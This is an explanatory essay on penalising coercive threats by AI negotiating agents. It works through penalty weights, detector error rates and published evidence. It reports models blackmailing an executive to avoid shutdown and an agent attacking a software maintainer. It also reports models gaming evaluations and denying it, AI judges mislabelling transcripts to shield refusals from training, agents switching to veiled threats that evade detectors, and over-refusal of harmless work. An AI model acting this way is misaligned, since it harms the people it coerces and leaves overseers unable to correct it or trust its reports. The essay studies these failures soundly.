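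In the model, an AI system chooses among many business strategies, such as ways of pricing insurance. A small share η of them are unethical, meaning that customers or regulators might later punish the company for using them. The system's estimates of return leave out this future cost, so unethical strategies look better than they are. Their apparent returns are higher on average by Δ, and also more spread out by a factor of 1 + γ because the omitted cost varies from one strategy to another. The system picks the strategy with the highest apparent return.

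Beale and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. Ethical returns had a standard deviation of 1 in the normal case. In the other case, they came from a distribution with fatter tails, in which extreme results are more common. The table gives the chance that the system chose an unethical strategy.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Normal returns | Fatter tails |
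|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

In the normal case with both advantages, the best of 9,000 ethical strategies is typically about 3.8 standard deviations above the ethical average. Unethical strategies have an average 0.5 higher and a standard deviation 1.2 times as large, so the best of 1,000 is typically at about 0.5 + 1.2 · 3.2, or 4.3, on the same scale. The best unethical strategy therefore usually beats the best ethical one, even though there are nine times as many ethical strategies.

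If designers add a penalty of 0.5 to every unethical strategy, they exactly cancel the average advantage of those strategies. This moves the system from the last row of the table to the one above, and with normal returns it still chooses an unethical strategy 54% of the time. A weight based on the average gain from threatening is therefore too low. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from the most profitable threats, because the search will find those.

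The problem worsens as the search grows. With normal returns and any extra spread, the chance of an unethical choice approaches 100% as the number of strategies increases, and the formulas imply that no fixed deduction can prevent this. With fat, power-law tails of exponent ν, the odds of an unethical choice approach (1 + γ)^ν times the odds of picking an unethical strategy at random. For γ = 0.5 and ν = 7, that multiple is about 17. Δ doesn't appear in the limit, so a fixed deduction eventually makes no difference. A weight that is adequate for one system may be too low for a more capable system that searches more widely.

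These results depend on assumptions that may not hold. The model assumes that the returns of different strategies are independent and, for the limits, unbounded above. It also assumes that, before the hidden cost, the unethical strategies' true returns are no worse than those of the other strategies, but Δ could be negative if threats mostly fail.

The model gives designers a way to look for a weight that is too low. Beale and colleagues recommend ranking a sample of strategies by apparent return and examining the top of the list by hand. For the negotiating agent, designers would read the most profitable conversations first. Even this check understates the danger, because in the normal case with both advantages, only 38.6% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, while the single best strategy had an 86.8% chance of being unethical.

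### When the weight is too high

Suppose the negotiating agent has four options. Silence gains nothing and scores 0. A firm offer gains 4 and scores 0.1, because the detector picks up a little menace in firm language. A blunt warning gains 7 and scores 0.4, and a threat of ruin gains 10 and scores 1. Under a proportional penalty, the agent chooses as follows:

| Weight | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | Threat of ruin |
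| 5 to 10 | Blunt warning |
| 10 to 40 | Firm offer |
| Above 40 | Silence |

Overman and Bayati prove that such a point always exists when there are finitely many situations and actions and every action other than the default has some penalty. The point is the largest ratio of gain to penalty score among all the actions, here 4/0.1 = 40, and beyond it the agent always chooses the default. Their guarantee on violations depends on such a point existing, because it requires a weight high enough to stop the agent altogether.

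The action with the most gain per unit of score disappears last, and it is often the most useful and least threatening thing the agent does. In the software experiment, an agent that always took the default would have avoided every planted flaw but solved 12% of the problems instead of 29%. In the adventure game, always taking the safest option earned 35 points instead of 54.

In language models, the same error appears as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Under the confidence rule, with a gain of 1 and a weight of 100, the agent declines anything with more than a 1% chance of being a threat. Given 10,000 firm messages, each with a 3% chance, it would send none of them, blocking about 9,700 harmless messages to prevent about 300 threats. This is the right choice if each threat is a hundred times as bad as a harmless message is good. If it is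 only twenty times as bad, the wholesaler loses 9,700 units of benefit to avoid 6,000 units of harm.

A heavy penalty can also stop an agent from learning to behave well. Suppose a new agent is clumsy, and 30% of its messages come across as threats. With a gain of 1 per message and a penalty weight of 10, each message earns −2 on average, so the agent learns to say nothing. It then never gets the practice that might have reduced the share to 2%, at which point each message would have earned 0.8 on average. Raising the weight gradually during training can avoid this.

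Excessive caution is easy to miss, because an agent that says nothing makes no threats. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports a similarly misleading record, although a heavy weight was not the cause. In DarkRoom, one of the three main methods had the fewest episodes over budget but almost never found its goal. Designers need a second test that counts how many firm but proper messages the agent withholds when it ought to send them.

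Silence can also do harm. If a customer who depends on the wholesaler sends a message just before a contract expires and gets no reply, the customer may take the silence as a threat. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the default does no harm, and they acknowledge that such a default is hard to find in some fields.

### Who should decide

The wholesaler is badly placed to set the weight, because it profits from a successful threat while the customer bears the harm. Bontempi's method would let buyers compare the values of different systems before choosing one, but the buyer here is the wholesaler, which has the same conflict of interest.

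Bajgar and Horenovsky propose deriving the penalties from the law. They would start with negative human rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property. An international convention would list the protected rights, and a system of courts or similar bodies would have the final say on whether an act violates them. AI systems would learn to predict those decisions before acting. Their designers would block any plan whose risk of a violation is above a very low limit, and would subtract a penalty proportional to the risk for plans below it.

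The severity of each violation would set the relative size of the penalties, so a risk of cutting off someone's finger would carry a smaller penalty than the same risk of killing them. The absolute size would depend on what the owner stands to gain, much as competition authorities scale a company's fine to its turnover. This approach is sensible because courts have long experience of ranking harms, and scaling to the owner's gains puts the penalties in the same units as those gains.

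Courts have also produced a large body of material to learn from, including more than 60,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. But most of it concerns people and governments, and Bajgar and Horenovsky warn that it contains the biases of its time. A judgment usually gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an act was lawful, while a penalty needs a number. Fines and sentences provide numbers, but they may also reflect factors that have little to do with the harm, such as the offender's record.

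Human rights law treats only a few rights as absolute, such as the right not to be tortured. Judges balance the others case by case, for example by weighing free speech against privacy. A system that learned from their decisions would learn this balancing too, so its penalty for the same words could vary with the situation.

The main difficulty for the negotiating agent is that hard bargaining is often legal. A court might well find that an AI system violated someone's rights by threatening violence or the destruction of property. But it might find nothing wrong with a warning that the wholesaler will stop supplying a customer who refuses a new price, even if the customer's business would not survive. Bajgar and Horenovsky intend their penalties as a minimum that other rules can add to, so the wholesaler, its customers or a regulator would still have to set the weight on lawful threats of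 that kind.

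## Whether the penalised score tracks threatening behaviour

An agent whose threat works never has to carry it out. If Alice threatens to advertise against Bob and he gives in, a score for the harm done is zero. A penalty on that score can therefore fall as the agent's threats get worse, whatever the penalty's shape or weight.

Suppose a threat would do 100 units of harm, but only if the customer refuses. The expected harm is 50 units if half of all customers comply, but only 1 unit if 99% comply. The penalty is therefore lower for threats that customers are less willing to defy.

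### Why a penalty on harm done fails

Suppose the agent earns 20 from each customer who complies and loses 1 for each unit of harm. If a share p of customers comply, a threat earns on average

20p − 100(1 − p)

This is −40 when p is 50% and 18.8 when p is 99%. The agent gains by threatening whenever p is above about 83%. Making the weight ten times as heavy raises that threshold to about 98%, but a threat still earns 9.8 when p is 99%. The agent then threatens fewer customers, but it still threatens those least able to refuse.

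The penalty can also favour graver threats. A hint about late deliveries might do 10 units of harm if carried out, and half of all customers might ignore it, so its expected harm is 5. The threat of ruin, if 99% of customers comply, has an expected harm of 1. A limit of 2 on expected harm would forbid the hint and allow the threat of ruin.

Designers could also count what customers give up by complying. But customers make concessions in ordinary bargaining too, so designers would have to work out which ones came from threats, which is difficult even with a complete record of the conversation. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, told one AI agent to coerce another into approving a request that the second had grounds to reject. The second agent approved after a threat 943 times. In 99.7% of those cases, it did so in its first reply or after the first agent had also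 argued its case, and it never gave the threat as its reason. The threats may have had no effect, or the arguments may have let the second agent give in without admitting it.

The penalty should therefore apply to the threat itself, at the moment the agent makes it, however the customer responds.

### How a classifier scores threats

Nobody can list every threatening sentence in advance, so the score usually has to come from a classifier, much as a learned cost model supplies the harm score in Safe RLHF. People or an AI judge label example messages as threats or not, and the classifier learns from these to estimate the probability that a new message is a threat. Designers can use that probability as c, or choose a cutoff and count every message above it as a threat. A lower cutoff catches more threats but causes more false alarms.

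The examples need to include actions as well as menacing language. When Smith, Guo and colleagues told models to coerce, the most common tactic was using a software tool to punish the target, in 65% of conversations. Explicit conditional threats appeared in 54%. A classifier that reads only messages would miss a punishment the agent imposes without comment.

Oesterheld and colleagues label their bargaining scenarios by several features that a threat classifier would also have to handle. Carrying out the threat may be immoral, as with physical violence, or may only leave the target worse off. The text may or may not say what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, or give a reason to believe the threat. A classifier trained mostly on violent threats could easily miss one involving supplies.

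A penalty can miscount a behaviour even when the behaviour is defined correctly. Craftax has achievement flags that record only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, so a penalty based on them would miss later kills of the same type. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* counted deaths directly instead. It also checked that an agent that never attacked registered no kills and an agent that always attacked registered many. Threat detectors need the same kind of check, with polite messages and obvious threats.

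### Missed threats and false alarms

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) reports errors for a classifier that judges whether short descriptions of actions are morally acceptable. The classifier caught 866 of 1,285 unacceptable actions (67%) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (22%). It was built to stop a robot arm from doing unsafe tasks, not to supply a training penalty, but its errors illustrate how a penalised score could fail to track threatening behaviour.

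Suppose a threat detector has the same error rates and the penalty weight w is 10, so each detected threat loses the agent 10 points. If the detector catches a share q of threats, the expected penalty per threat is q · w, which is 6.7 here. The agent then gains on average by making a threat worth 8 points, although the designers meant to deter any threat worth less than 10. Dividing the weight by q raises it to 14.8 and restores the expected penalty to 10.

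That is enough if the agent's only alternative is silence. If it could send a harmless message instead, false alarms matter too. With a false-alarm rate of f, a harmless message has an expected penalty of f · w, so the expected penalty for a threat is only (q − f) · w higher.

| Weight | Expected penalty, threat | Expected penalty, harmless message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
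| 14.8 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 21.9 | 14.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

At a penalty weight of 21.9, a threat scores 10 points worse than a harmless message, but a firm offer that gains 4 points is no longer worth making.

False alarms also outnumber correct detections when threats are rare. If 1% of 10,000 messages were threats, this detector would catch about 67 of the 100 threats and flag about 2,140 harmless messages, so about 97% of the penalties would fall on harmless messages.

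Dividing the weight by q, the share of threats detected, fails in a different way if the agent can change q. Suppose the detector catches 90% of blunt threats and 10% of veiled ones, and three quarters of the agent's threats are blunt at first. Then q is 70%, so the designers raise the weight from 10 to 14.3. The expected penalty is now 12.9 for a blunt threat and 1.4 for a veiled one. If a threat of either kind gains the agent 8 points, it gives up blunt threats and keeps making veiled ones, and q falls to 10%. A weight of 100 would deter veiled threats too, but with a false-alarm rate of 5%, harmless messages would lose an average of 5 points each.

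Designers therefore need to keep measuring q during training by having people read a random sample of messages, including unflagged ones. Earlier research cited in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) also found that penalising what a monitor sees can teach a model to hide its intentions.

### When the judge objects to the penalty

If the classifier is a language model, its error rate can depend on what the designers do with its labels. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

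Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the prompt said that non-compliant transcripts would become negative training examples, and in 16.7% when it said that compliant transcripts would. For Claude Opus 4.8, the corresponding error rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7% even under the first prompt, but the model then usually gave no valid label, mostly because it refused to.

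Models from other companies made far fewer errors, between 1% and 14%. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to see as morally important, so the comparison between companies is not fair. A judge might also have no moral reason to excuse a threat. Still, if designers measure q before they attach a penalty to the labels, q may change afterwards.

### The blackmail tests

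Much of the evidence that language models make coercive threats unprompted comes from a test that Anthropic published in June 2025. The model, working as an email assistant at a fictional company, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at 5 p.m. OKdiario's *Esta IA intentó chantajear a un directivo* describes a run in which Claude threatened to tell the man's wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown, although the researchers had not told it to blackmail anyone.

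*AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the tests covered 16 models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate among Claude models, at 96%, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

The 96% figure comes from a test in which the researchers deliberately closed off other ways of preventing the shutdown. OKdiario notes that models preferred ethical options when they had them. The test shows what a model may do when a threat looks like the only way to reach its goal, so the figure is not an estimate of how often deployed models blackmail people.

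The scenario is also now famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated it, along with one about corporate espionage, on models from four companies, and no model took the harmful action. The researchers attributed this to training that now covers the published scenarios and concluded that a real test would need harder, less public ones.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* reports that Anthropic researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional" while it read the emails. Sonnet 4.5 normally never threatens blackmail in this scenario, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched those patterns off. NDTV gives no rate, and switching off the patterns may have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning. Even so, a lack of threats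 in this test is clearly weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

A low blackmail rate does not rule out other misconduct. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models blackmailed in at most 0.3% of runs after being fine-tuned on apparently benign examples of AI agents at work. But they leaked information in 11.0% or 15.5% of runs, depending on which AI model had written the examples, up from 4.6% before the fine-tuning.

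### Newer evidence of threats

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures across 14 models in simulated workplaces. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and used it to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The researchers deliberately searched for troubling cases and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against using their failure rates to rank the models.

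They also describe a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind. This happened without an artificial scenario, but a single incident cannot show how often agents behave this way.

In the newest large study, Smith, Guo and colleagues instructed the models to coerce, so it measures something different. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run of three simulated reviews. In 64% to 91% of runs, they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person. Across all the tests, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240.

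In a task where two agents had to agree on a meeting time, a coercing agent got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% without coercion. But 44.7% of the negotiations ended with no meeting, partly because these runs allowed fewer turns. The gain from threatening, b in the earlier examples, can therefore be large or negative, depending on the counterpart.

### Training against blackmail

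No published study appears to have trained a language model with an explicit penalty on coercive threats and then measured how often it threatened. The closest work is *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of how Anthropic reduced blackmail. Its experiments mostly trained models to imitate good responses. The paper mentions that reinforcement learning on the same prompts, "with appropriately aligned rewards", had similar effects, but gives no weights or penalty formula.

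The first attempt by Kutasov and colleagues used about 10,000 scenarios that resembled the tests, each with a response in which the model behaved properly. The average rate of misconduct over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. The results were even worse when they chose the responses with the preference model that supplied scores in ordinary training. They think this preference model was poorly calibrated about proper behaviour in such situations. A penalty based on its scores would presumably have had the same weakness.

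Training on responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving properly cut the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But these models did not score better on a broader, held-out audit of misconduct. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, gave equally good results on the three tests and better results on the audit. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

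Sonnet 4.5 is one of two released models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. This fits NDTV's report that it sometimes threatened blackmail once it could no longer tell that the scenario was fictional.

### How models exploit imperfect scores

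Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a rule still follows it when a flawed reward favours breaking it. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on programming tasks whose automatic checks it could pass by cheating. On a separate set of tasks that it could solve only by cheating, its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Versions that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat.

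Rewarding the models for following the rules in chat during the same training did not reduce their cheating on programming tasks. About a quarter of the training consisted of chat questions, some of them about not gaming a metric, and an AI judge graded the answers. A penalty on threats in chat might likewise do little to stop an agent that threatens through tools.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests written in a particular style. Every model then also took harmful actions more often on the agentic misalignment test, the family of scenarios that includes blackmail. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models that had been taught the rules argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without that training. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that flawed rewards may have contributed to recent incidents,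 such as the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face's servers, in which the agents' reasoning had noted that the target was out of scope.

Leading models also exploit scores. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, each task came with a file containing the answer. Cheating rates ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6, according to a second-hand account, 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*. The instructions did not forbid using the file, so some of the counted cheating may be ordinary resourcefulness.

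Both tests show that capable models often get high scores in ways their designers did not intend, though neither test involves threats or a penalty on them. A gap in a threat detector would give a model another unintended way to score well.

### Why a limit met in training can fail in use

Ramirez and colleagues object to fixed penalties because designers can check compliance only after training. Designers who use an adjusting multiplier also need that check, because the multiplier enforces the limit only in training situations and only on what the detector measures.

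An agent that behaves exactly as it did in training can still exceed a limit on threats if it meets a different mix of situations. Suppose the wholesaler permits threats in at most 5% of negotiations. After training, its agent threatens 20% of the customers who have no other supplier and none of the rest. If such customers make up a tenth of the training cases, the overall rate is 2%, which is within the limit. If they make up half of the real customers, the rate is 10%.

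An agent may also behave differently in settings that its training left out. Kutasov and colleagues attribute blackmail by Claude 4 models largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, while the test gave the model tools and let it act alone. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations sped up improvement on the tests, even though the model never needed to use the tools. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

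Held-out tests, which use situations kept out of training, can reveal such failures. Oesterheld and colleagues trained a model only on scenarios where carrying out the threat would be immoral, then tested it on scenarios where the cost was only economic. They were training models to respond to threats, but the same split would suit a penalty on making them. The wholesaler could penalise threats of violence in training, then test whether the agent threatens to cut off supplies. A different detector, or human reviewers, should score the results, because an agent that has exploited gaps in the first detector would otherwise pass.

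A test that finds no threats can only put an upper limit on how often the agent makes them, and that limit depends on the size of the test. If n independent negotiations contain no threats, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 negotiations the limit is 1%, or up to 1,000 threats in 100,000 negotiations. If the reviewers catch only 67% of threats, the limit rises to about 1.5%. Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times per model, and their method gives an upper limit of about 16% for a model that never misbehaved in those runs. These limits apply only to situations like those tested, and only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does outside them.

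### Whether an imperfect penalty still helps

A defender of penalties can accept all of this and reply that a penalty that misses some threats is better than none. With a weight of 10 and a detector that catches 67% of threats, the expected penalty is 6.7, so the agent gives up every threat worth less than that, provided it can't switch to threats that the detector misses more often. If most threats are worth less than 6.7, the penalty prevents most of them.

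Some evidence supports this reply. In Craftax, penalties brought violations close to zero, even when the experimenters counted them in a setting without penalties. Claude models almost never made threats when Smith, Guo and colleagues gave them prompts that demanded coercion, in scenarios that differ from the blackmail test. Something in their training evidently carried over, although the study can't show what, and Sonnet 4.6 mostly refused the whole task. Restraint can also persist after training with a flawed reward. After Khursheed and colleagues had rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models that had learned the rules still cheated on simple writing tasks about half as often as the original model.

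The main risk is that a penalty improves the test result more than the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like those in a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. The wholesaler might then give its agent more customers and less supervision because of a score that is no longer a good measure of the agent's behaviour. An imperfect penalty is therefore easier to justify if the designers keep some tests out of training and use those results, rather than the penalised score, to decide how much the agent may do alone.
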